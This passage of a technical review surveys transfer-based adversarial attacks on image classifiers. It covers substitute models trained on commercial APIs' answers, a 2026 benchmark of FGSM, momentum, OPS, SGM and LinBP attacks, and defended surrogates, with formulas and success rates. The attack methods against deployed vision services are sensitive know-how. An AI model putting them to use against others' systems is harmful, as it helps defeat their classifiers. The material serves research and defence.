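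The size of those drops is doubtful, because the accuracies appear to have been measured on the same images that the classifiers were trained on. With the basic features, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 54.3% on clean images and 30.4% on adversarial ones. But in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images held out of training, it scored only 26.9% without any attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training image, and a small change to an image may be enough to stop it from finding the stored copy, so much of the apparent drop could come from failing to match memorised images.

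The linear SVM is better evidence. It scored 42.0% on clean images and 41.3% in cross-validation, so it had memorised little. The perturbations were computed without any knowledge of HOG, but they still cut its accuracy by about a third, to 27.4%.

FGSM also did more damage than PGD in every test on HOG features. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its perturbation too closely to details of the surrogate that HOG features don't preserve. Their AlexNet shows the same pattern, with 77% accuracy under FGSM and 83% under PGD, although they present the HOG result as a reversal of the usual order between neural networks. Overfitting to the surrogate may well be the cause, but if so, it isn't specific to hand-designed features. They used one dataset and one surrogate and did not repeat any run with a different random seed, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

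### Copying a model through its answers

Training a surrogate normally requires a large set of labelled images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can get the labels from the victim model. The attacker sends it images, trains a local copy on its answers, and then makes adversarial examples for the copy. The attacker sees only the label the victim assigns to each image, not the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues called the copy a "substitute", meaning a surrogate trained to imitate one particular victim.

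Papernot et al. tested their attack on MetaMind, a company whose online service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded the MNIST training images and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. Starting from 150 test digits, they trained a substitute model to imitate the classifier. The MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range (ε = 0.3).

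In a second attempt, they began with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute had only 67% accuracy on MNIST, but its adversarial examples still fooled the MetaMind network 78.72% of the time. Evidently a substitute can classify poorly and still work, as long as its boundaries between classes lie near the target's.

Against a victim model that Papernot and colleagues ran on their own computers, the success rate rose from 22.35% to 85.22% when the perturbation size ε doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. They also tried nine designs for the substitute model. At ε = 0.4, the success rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across these designs and was highest for the one identical to the victim's, though they describe the choice of design as having limited impact.

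*Transferability in Machine Learning* reports attacks on similar services from Amazon and Google. The classifiers had about 92% accuracy on ordinary test digits. Each entry below is the share of adversarial examples that the hosted classifier misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Substitute and number of queries | Amazon (%) | Google (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 800 | 87.44 | 84.50 |
| Logistic regression, 800 | 96.19 | 88.94 |
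| Neural network, 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68 | 91.57 |
| Logistic regression, 2,000 (refined method) | 95.83 | 97.72 |
| Neural network, 6,400 | 96.78 | 97.17 |
| Logistic regression, 6,400 | 96.43 | 92.05 |

Logistic regression, the simpler substitute, did better with only 800 queries. For Amazon, Papernot and colleagues found the reason in the online documentation, which described the service's model as logistic regression. Google did not disclose its method. When the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data and had Google's service train a new classifier, adversarial examples from a new substitute still fooled that classifier 94.2% of the time after 800 queries and every time after 6,400.

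The researchers attacked digit classifiers that the three companies' services had trained for them, on images that the researchers had chosen. They told the companies about the results. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests was the Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data. Google's Cloud Vision API was a different product, which Google trained on its own large collection of images. The experiments showed that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect it, but they didn't show whether a company's own image classifier would fail in the same way.

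### Photographs and chosen labels

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended the transfer experiments from digits to ImageNet. They used three ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two convolutional networks without residual blocks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested the attacks on 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, so every error on the altered images was due to the attack.

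They made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four. For targeted attacks, they picked a wrong label very different in meaning from the right one. They also attacked four networks together by adjusting one image until the four gave the chosen label a high average probability, then tested that image on the fifth.

| Victim | Untargeted success, one surrogate (%) | Targeted success, one surrogate (%) | Targeted success, four surrogates (%) |
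|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 1–4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 0–3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 1 | 11 |

Untargeted examples transferred readily, and those made on ResNet surrogates fooled ResNet-50 no more often than those made on VGG-16. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the examples from VGG-16, 82% of those from ResNet-152 and 79% of those from ResNet-101.

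Adversarial examples made with a single surrogate almost never made the unseen network predict the chosen label, and larger perturbations didn't help. Using four surrogates together raised the success rate from at most 4% to between 11% and 46%. With 100 images, these percentages have standard errors of up to five points, far too small to explain the increase. The ResNets may have been easier to attack because two of the four surrogates were also ResNets when the target was one, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. Untargeted attacks with four surrogates fooled the unseen network at least 94% of the time.

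These perturbations were much larger than today's budgets allow. The root mean square change was about 23 on the 0–255 scale with one surrogate and about 30 for the targeted attacks with four surrogates. A budget of 16/255 would cap it at 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2, the examples still fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

Forcing a classifier to give a chosen wrong label is difficult partly because few labels can be reached from a given image. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph by varying distances across the plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on that plane. Many directions lead easily out of the correct class, but an attacker who steps along a single gradient will usually not find a particular wrong class.

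They then sent the images to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. Unlike the classifiers in the MetaMind, Amazon and Google tests, this was the company's own model, trained on data the researchers had never seen and with a different set of labels. They did not query it to build a surrogate. Most of the untargeted examples fooled it. Among the targeted examples, 57% of those made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with four surrogates received labels unrelated to the photograph. Clarifai's labels were close to the target for 2% and 18% respectively. For instance, it labelled a picture of rose hips "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" after an attack that aimed for "stupa", a Buddhist shrine.

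These results were real but modest evidence that a commercial system was vulnerable. The perturbations were large, and the researchers judged by eye whether a label was related to the picture or close to the target. Even so, targeted attacks built on a single surrogate model succeeded only 2% of the time.

### How many directions two models share

For adversarial examples to transfer between two models, perturbations in some of the same directions must cause errors in both. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count these shared directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*.

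Their method again treats the loss as roughly linear near an image. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points straight along the gradient raises the loss most. Suppose that a fraction α of that rise is already enough to cause an error. How many perturbations of the same length, all perpendicular to one another, can each achieve it? By Pythagoras, the squares of their fractions add up to at most 1, so k such perturbations need k × α² ≤ 1, which gives

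k ≤ 1/α²

The number of directions also can't exceed the number of pixels. There can be up to four independent directions if half of the full rise is necessary, and up to 100 if a tenth is enough. Tramèr and colleagues built such sets of perturbations on one MNIST network and counted how many fooled it and how many also fooled a second network.

For two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, they found 44 working directions on average, of which 25 transferred. Random mixtures of the working directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. For two convolutional networks they found 15 directions, of which only about two transferred. The paper's abstract gives the figure of 25, but two is more relevant to convolutional image classifiers such as ResNets. Neither experiment used a ResNet, and results from digits of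 784 pixels may not apply to photographs with 150,528 values.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another. The same arithmetic helps explain how adversarial examples can still transfer between such networks. If a small fraction of the maximum rise in the loss is enough to cause an error, a large enough perturbation can cause one even when it is only slightly aligned with the victim network's gradient.

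Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. Moving from a digit in the adversarial direction, they reached the boundary of an undefended network at an ℓ2 distance of 1.64. The boundary of a second undefended network was on average only 0.32 from the first, and that of an adversarially trained network was 0.63 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past all three. This fits what happened when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations, and it explains why that adversarially trained network still failed on examples from an undefended one.

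They could even fool classifiers without a surrogate model. To attack classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, they shifted each digit a fixed distance towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A person could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. At least in a task this simple, some adversarial directions can therefore be found from the data alone, without training a model.

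Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being vulnerable to the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values, on the same images of 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The sign of the pixels' product now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. After training on these images, the quadratic model failed when the centre pixels changed, the linear model failed under ordinary perturbations, and neither attack worked on the other model.

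## From one ResNet-50 to twelve other systems: the 2026 benchmark

Liu and colleagues showed that adversarial examples transfer between ImageNet classifiers, but they used very large perturbations and only five networks. Researchers have since published more than a hundred methods for improving transfer. Many chose their own victim models and comparison methods, so their success rates are hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred of these attacks under the same conditions.

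They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and a budget of 16/255. In most tests the surrogate was an undefended ResNet-50 and the attack took ten steps of 1.6/255. They tried the finished images on the ResNet-50 itself and on twelve other systems. Seven of those are undefended networks: the convolutional VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The other five use a defence:

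- AT is a network with adversarial training.
- HGD puts a denoising network in front of the classifier, trained so that the classifier's internal features match those of the clean image.
- RS, or randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote.
- NRP is another cleaning network, trained to undo perturbations that distort a network's internal features.
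- DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model.

### Ten steps do worse than one

One-step FGSM fools the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, which the attack never used, on 54.6%. Its iterated version, I-FGSM, fools the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. On ViT, the rate drops from 11.9% with FGSM to 7.5% with I-FGSM. I-FGSM is the stronger white-box attack, but it transfers worse than FGSM to all twelve of the other systems.

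Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate. Hsain and colleagues suggested the same explanation when PGD transferred worse than FGSM in their tests on HOG features. The ResNet-50's gradient includes some directions that would also cause errors in other networks and some that depend on its particular weights. I-FGSM recomputes that gradient ten times and takes a step along it each time, so more and more of the perturbation exploits details of the ResNet-50 that VGG-16 doesn't share.

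A simpler difference, the size of the changes, may also contribute. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so it moves a value that far only if the gradient has the same sign at every step. If three of the ten steps go the other way, the value ends up 6.4/255 from where it started. I-FGSM therefore tends to make smaller changes, and the success rates alone can't separate that effect from overfitting.

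### Momentum

The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

g(t+1) = μ × g(t) + ∇ₓ loss(x(t), y) / ‖∇ₓ loss(x(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = Clip( x(t) + α × sign(g(t+1)) )

The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Dividing each gradient by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, stops one large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's rescaled gradients in three successive steps are 3, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice and then down. MI-FGSM has running totals of 3, 5 and 4, so it moves the pixel up all three times.

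With momentum, a direction that the gradient favours only briefly has little influence on the accumulated total. Adding momentum raises the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT, while the ResNet-50 still fails on 99.9% of the images. Steadier signs also produce larger changes to the pixels, so some of the gain may come from using more of the perturbation budget.

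### Neighbouring points and flat regions

Variance tuning looks at gradients around the current image as well as at it. It computes the difference

V(x) = average of ∇loss(x′) over points x′ near x − ∇loss(x)

and adds V(x) to the gradient in the momentum formula. As Wang, Ge and colleagues write the method, the two ∇loss(x) terms cancel, and what remains is simply the average gradient over the neighbourhood.

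That average is also the gradient of the average loss. Averaging nearly removes narrow peaks in the loss but preserves broad ones, so the attack moves the image toward broad peaks. If another network's loss surface is roughly the same but shifted slightly, an image in the middle of a broad peak still has a high loss there, whereas the shift would take it off a narrow peak. The enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred well for a similar reason. The variance-tuned attack, VMI-FGSM, reaches 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on ViT.

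Other attacks search for flat regions explicitly. PGN, short for penalizing gradient norm, maximises the loss minus a penalty λ‖∇loss(x)‖, because a large gradient means that the surface is steep. Differentiating the penalty requires second derivatives, which are expensive for an image with 150,528 values. PGN estimates them from the gradients at two nearby points. With u for the gradient rescaled to length one, h for a small distance and δ = λ/h, the direction to follow becomes approximately

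(1 − δ) × ∇loss(x) + δ × ∇loss(x − h × u)

This mixes the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is lower. MEF (maximin expected flatness) searches for an image whose loss stays high even at the worst nearby points, which it approximates by sampling. Of the attacks that change only how the gradient is computed and used, MEF transfers best, with success rates of 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT.

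### Transforming the image

A person can still recognise a dog after someone has shrunk or shifted the photograph, and so can most classifiers. Input-transformation attacks use this by replacing the gradient at each step with an average over N altered copies of the current image:

(1/N) × sum of ∇ₓ loss(Tᵢ(x), y)

Each Tᵢ is a random transformation. Transforming the image and then running the ResNet-50 is like running a slightly different network, so the attacker gets many related surrogates without training any. DIM, the earliest of these methods in the benchmark, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image, so it also samples neighbouring points.

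The last column below leaves out the ResNet-50, on which the attacker made the images.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | ViT (%) | AT (%) | Average of the 12 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
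| PGN | 98.7 | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| BSR | 99.0 | 96.8 | 54.3 | 44.8 | 71.9 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 90.4 |

OPS is by far the most successful attack. It fools every undefended network on more than 90% of the images. Against DiffPure, it succeeds on 88.9%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

The comparison fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. In ten steps, an attack that averages 20 gradients per step computes 200 gradients, while I-FGSM computes ten. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask future papers to report the amount of computation. It matters for judging which idea is cleverest, but probably less for security, because the attacker computes the gradients offline on their own computer.

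An average can also obscure opposite effects on different systems. TIM, which smooths the gradient with a blurring filter, averages a 38.8% success rate across all thirteen systems, barely above MI-FGSM's 38.3%. But it raises the success rate on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% and lowers it on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%.

### More than one surrogate

The benchmark also includes attacks that use the ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. The basic version, which goes back to Liu and colleagues, averages the four networks' predictions. Its results on those four networks are white-box, so a fair comparison with a single-surrogate attack uses only the other nine systems. On those nine, MI-FGSM averages 27.7% with the ResNet-50 alone, and the basic ensemble averages 52.2%. OPS reaches 87.7% with a single surrogate.

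More elaborate ways of combining the networks add little here. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust each network's weight or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging, but their results don't support this. Across all thirteen systems, plain averaging scores a mean of 66.8%, while the four methods they cite score 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%.

Other methods change the surrogate itself. The skip gradient method favours the gradient that flows through a ResNet's skip connections. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow those of the data distribution. It averages 86.4% overall and outperforms OPS on the adversarially trained network, with 70.8% against 60.9%.

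### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks transfer far less often than untargeted ones, even though they run for 300 steps instead of ten. BSR makes VGG-16 give a wrong label on 96.8% of the images, but the chosen label on only 27.2%. On ViT, the rates are 54.3% and 4.4%.

L2T, which learns during the attack which transformations to apply, has the best average in this group. It gets the chosen label on 80.5% of the images with VGG-16 and 41.5% with ViT, so an attacker with a single surrogate can now do much better than the few percent that Liu and colleagues found. L2T succeeds on only 0.2% of the images against the adversarially trained network, 2.9% against DiffPure and none against randomised smoothing, but on 86.8% against HGD. The plain ensemble attack, which greatly helped Liu and colleagues against convolutional networks, gets the chosen label on at most 0.9% of the images with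 any of the four transformers.

OPS has some odd targeted results. It scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained network and 39.1% on DiffPure, where most other attacks are close to zero, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. It would be surprising if adversarial training made a network easier to steer towards a chosen label. Perhaps these columns count any wrong label as a success. The figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

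### What the success rate counts

The benchmark's success rates include images that the victim model would have labelled wrongly without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, where FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%, and the weakest attack in the benchmark still scores 38.4%. Because the rate varies so little between attacks, most of these successes are probably images the network would have misclassified anyway.

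Suppose the network misclassifies a share e of the unaltered images and still gets those wrong after the attack. If the measured rate is r, the attack has fooled

(r − e) / (1 − e)

of the images that the network originally got right. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't report e for this network. If it were 38%, I-FGSM would have fooled only about 3% of those images and OPS about 37%. OPS would still be a serious attack, but the apparent 40% success of the simple ones would nearly vanish.

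The published averages also include the surrogate, ResNet-50. Including it barely changes the average for OPS, which is 91.2% with it and 90.4% without, but makes I-FGSM look stronger. I-FGSM trails FGSM by only 2.6 points in the published averages, but by 7.0 points when the surrogate is left out.

PyTorch's standard image library now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. These are more robust than the old ones, so a success rate against "ResNet-50" depends on which weights the researchers used. Some papers also test images with fractional pixel values, such as 121.6, which an ordinary image file would round. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend using the newer weights and saving the images as files before testing them.

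The benchmark is most useful for showing how little some newer methods add. AI-FGTM (2022) averages 36.3%, below the 38.3% of MI-FGSM (2018), and MaskBlock (2025) scores 41.8%, below the 49.6% of DIM (2019). Wang, Ge and colleagues blame papers that left out strong earlier methods or compared an input transformation only with weaker kinds of attack. A low score in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published result was wrong, because the method might do better with a different surrogate or its original settings.

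### The same attacks under stricter rules

A budget of 16/255 is easier to see than 4/255 and may also exaggerate how well the attacks work. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a large untargeted perturbation can damage the picture enough that several networks fail without sharing a weakness. They used 500 images that every tested network classified correctly before the attacks, reduced the budget to 4/255, and added targeted attacks. The surrogate was again an undefended ResNet-50, and the victims were undefended ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B networks.

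| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 (%) | Any wrong label, 4/255 (%) | Chosen label, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

At 4/255, the untargeted attacks still worked on the surrogate ResNet-50, with OPS fooling it on 96.4% of the images and MEF on all of them. PGD's step size here was a quarter of the budget, so a pixel value could reach the limit in four steps, but PGD still transferred badly. Small pixel changes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason I-FGSM does so poorly in the benchmark.

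Damage to the image alone is also unlikely to explain these results, because if any perturbation of 16/255 ruined the image, PGD would have done much better than 6.2%. The pattern of the perturbation matters a great deal, though OPS could still be producing patterns that obscure the object for any viewer. Plain PGD at 16/255 on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time, more than OPS did from the undefended ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual test overstates transfer, but it could equally mean that the robust network is a better surrogate because its gradients point to features that other networks use.

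MEF fools Swin on 88.3% of the images in the February benchmark and on 43.8% here, with the same budget and the same kind of surrogate. Different versions of the networks or different attack settings must account for much of the gap, because by the formula above, ordinary errors alone could explain it only if Swin misclassified 79% of the unaltered images. The benchmark's 91.2% for OPS therefore applies to one set of networks at a large budget and doesn't predict how often OPS would fool another classifier.

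### Robust surrogates for robust victims

An undefended ResNet-50 is a poor surrogate for a defended network, even one with the same architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and OPS examples did so 2.2% of the time. PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time.

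PGD did better between adversarially trained networks, fooling them on an average of 5.8% of images across ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. This rate is low partly because these networks are hard to fool even with full access. A white-box PGD attack on ViT-B fooled it on 42.0% of the images, and PGD examples made on Swin-B fooled it on 13.6%, about a third as many.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain this by labelling each pixel value by whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower it or hardly change it. The resulting maps agree between robust networks but show almost no agreement when either network is undefended. The team also notes that OPS, an attack designed for transfer, averaged 5.9% between the robust networks, no better than plain PGD, and infers that the shared weakness matters more than the attack. This holds only for the small budget, since at 16/255 OPS averaged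 48.5% and PGD 37.2%.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum found the same pattern on a larger scale in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They ran nine attacks with 181 models in all, using perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Defended" here covers several kinds of defence from RobustBench. The ImageNet error rates below are averages over the nine attacks, and the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

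| Surrogate | Error of 68 undefended victims (%) | Error of 17 defended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 32.4 | 32.6 |

Attackers did best when their surrogate matched the victim. Against defended victims, switching to a defended surrogate raised the damage from 1.7 points to 4.2, and from 2.5 to 9.0 on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only undefended surrogates severely underestimate the risk to defended models. The relative increase is large, but the defences still work well in absolute terms.

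The choice of victim models also matters at the small budget. At 4/255, OPS raised the error of Fenaux and colleagues' undefended ImageNet models by 43.7 percentage points, equivalent to more than half of the images those models had classified correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured 14.3% with the same attack and budget on their three newer networks.

The defended surrogate's degree of robustness seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten CIFAR-10 surrogates of increasing robustness, and for each attack the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten models, a moderate effect could still exist in either direction.

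Sharing a defence increased transfer much more among purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made PGD examples through one diffusion purifier at 4/255 and tested them on eight others, including simple blurring and JPEG compression. The examples succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of the images. Every system had the same undefended ResNet-50 behind the purifier, and the attacker knew this, so the attack was easier than one on an unknown classifier. But sharing a classifier wasn't enough to make examples transfer well. Those made through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those made through the diffusion purifier.

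If attackers gain from matching the defence, it might pay to hide whether a model has one. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker wants the highest error rate and the defender the lowest. With VNI-FGSM, a relative of the momentum attacks above, an undefended surrogate causes 58.16% error on undefended ImageNet victims and 30.01% on defended ones. A defended surrogate causes 34.84% and 36.41%. Suppose the defender secretly uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker's two choices are equally good when

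58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error of 36.07% either way. A defender who has to announce one fixed choice will pick the defended model, and the attacker then gets 36.41%.

Openness therefore helps the attacker by 0.34 percentage points in this case. Fenaux and colleagues found that it helped by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and made no difference in the rest. A different selection of defended models could easily shift the averages by more than that. Secrecy protects the model so little because an attacker who doesn't know whether it has a defence can assume that it does.

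## Skip connections and transfer from residual networks

The skip gradient method (SGM), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, depends on the surrogate's architecture, whereas most attacks in the benchmark work the same way on any surrogate. SGM computes a ResNet's gradient so that more of it comes through the skip connections and less through the convolutional layers. Wu and colleagues took the method's success as evidence that skip connections are a security weakness.

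### Eight paths through three blocks

The derivative of a residual block is 1 + F′, where F is the block's correction, so the gradient through three blocks is

∂loss/∂z(0) = ∂loss/∂z(3) × (1 + F₃′)(1 + F₂′)(1 + F₁′)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₃′ + F₁′F₂′ + F₁′F₃′ + F₂′F₃′ + F₁′F₂′F₃′

Each term is one path from the loss back to the input. The 1 is the path through every skip connection, and the last term is the path through every block's convolutional layers.

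SGM multiplies each F′ by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, so the gradient along a path through the layers of k blocks is multiplied by γᵏ. If F′ is 0.8 in each of three blocks, the total gradient without decay is 1.8³ = 5.832, and the pure skip path contributes 17% of it. With γ = 0.5, the total is 1.4³ = 2.744, and the skip path contributes 36%.

| Blocks whose layers the path uses | Number of paths | Total without decay | Total with γ = 0.5 |
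|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (17%) | 1 (36%) |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 (41%) | 1.2 (44%) |
| 2 | 3 | 1.92 (33%) | 0.48 (17%) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.512 (9%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The attacker changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. The method needs no extra computation, but the gradient it produces is no longer the true gradient of the loss.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the decay has an effect only if it flips that sign. The drop from 5.832 to 2.744 doesn't, but in a real network F′ is a matrix, and different paths can push the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose the skip path contributes 1 to a pixel's gradient and a path through one block's layers contributes −1.5. The true gradient is −0.5, so an ordinary attack darkens the pixel. With γ = 0.5 the sum is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so SGM brightens it.

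A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and therefore 65,536 paths. If F′ were 0.8 in every block, the path that uses only skip connections would supply less than 0.01% of the gradient. Setting γ = 0.2 would raise that share to about 9%.

### The 2020 experiments

Wu and colleagues first experimented on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. Cutting off the gradient through the convolutional layers of the last two blocks raised the attack's success rate on VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. Cutting it off everywhere would leave the attack with too little information about the image, so SGM weakens the gradient through the convolutional layers instead of removing it.

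In their main tests, Wu and colleagues used eight surrogates: five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and three DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly. Of the ten victims, seven were undefended and three had adversarial training on examples from several networks. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255. They took ten steps of 2/255 against undefended victims and 20 against defended ones. γ was 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. The best value depended on the surrogate but hardly on the victim, so an attacker can tune γ on a second network of their own.

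These are the success rates with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. DI is the benchmark's DIM without momentum.

| Attack | VGG-19 (%) | SENet-154 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | Defended Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.0 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 12.5 |
| PGD with momentum | 65.4 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| DI | 74.0 | 57.5 | 54.0 | 28.5 |
| SGM | 79.9 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 31.6 |

On the defended network, blurring the gradient did better than SGM, reaching 45.4%, and combining the two reached 52.6%. SGM also strengthened other methods against undefended networks. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, momentum and DI together fooled the six other networks on 71% to 87% of the images, and adding SGM raised that to 80% to 94%.

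Larger pixel changes can't explain SGM's lead over momentum. The root mean square change was 6.3 on the 0–255 scale for PGD, 7.7 for SGM and 12.6 for momentum. SGM transferred better than momentum while changing the image much less. (For momentum itself, this supports the suspicion that part of the gain comes from using more of the budget.)

Wu and colleagues believe that the skip paths transfer better because they carry more low-level information, which different networks share. Their one-step results suggest that SGM's altered gradient is also a better guide to the loss some distance from the image, where a single large step lands. In a white-box attack on the surrogate, ResNet-152, SGM raised the success rate of FGSM from 71.5% to 76.9%. If the decay only removed directions peculiar to the surrogate, it should have made this attack weaker.

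### The 2026 re-test

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran SGM with momentum on a ResNet-50 in their benchmark, so the fair comparison is with momentum alone. Adding SGM raises the average attack success rate across all thirteen systems from 38.3% to 46.5%. The rate rises from 57.9% to 73.2% on VGG-16, but only from 14.5% to 18.9% on ViT and by less than a percentage point on the adversarially trained network.

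SGM does improve transfer, but the effect is strongest on other convolutional networks. Excluding the surrogate, SGM averages 42.1%, compared with 33.1% for momentum alone and 45.6% for DIM. Wu and colleagues found that SGM beat the resizing method used in DIM on every undefended victim other than the surrogate. In the re-test, SGM still leads on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but DIM leads on Inception-v3 and all four transformers.

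### Letting gradient through the ReLUs

Two other attacks change a different part of the backward pass. A ReLU's derivative is zero for a negative input, so backpropagation discards the gradient there. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, asked whether the attacker would do better to keep that gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. If so, examples made on a more linear surrogate should transfer better. To test this, researchers removed the ReLUs from the last two groups of layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. I-FGSM examples made on the original network fooled a Wide ResNet on 64.3% of the images. Those made on the altered network fooled it on 76.7%, even though removing the ReLUs had reduced the surrogate's accuracy. After some retraining of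 the altered network, the rate reached 91.4%.

The linear backpropagation (LinBP) attack needs no retraining. It runs the forward pass as usual but ignores the ReLUs in the later layers during the backward pass. It fooled the Wide ResNet on 91.6% of the images.

Residual blocks need one more adjustment. Without the ReLU's zeros, more gradient flows through a block's layers, and the skip connection's share falls, which is the opposite of what SGM tries to achieve. Guo and colleagues therefore replace the block's derivative with

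1 + α × (product of the weights)

where α scales the second term back to the size it had with the ReLU in place. The method restores the missing directions without letting them drown out the skip path.

On ImageNet, they changed the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 and ran 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.05 of the brightness range, about 13/255. Five victim models classified all the original images correctly. I-FGSM fooled them on an average of 38.6% of the images, SGM on 52.1%, LinBP on 75.5%, and SGM and LinBP combined on 78.9%.

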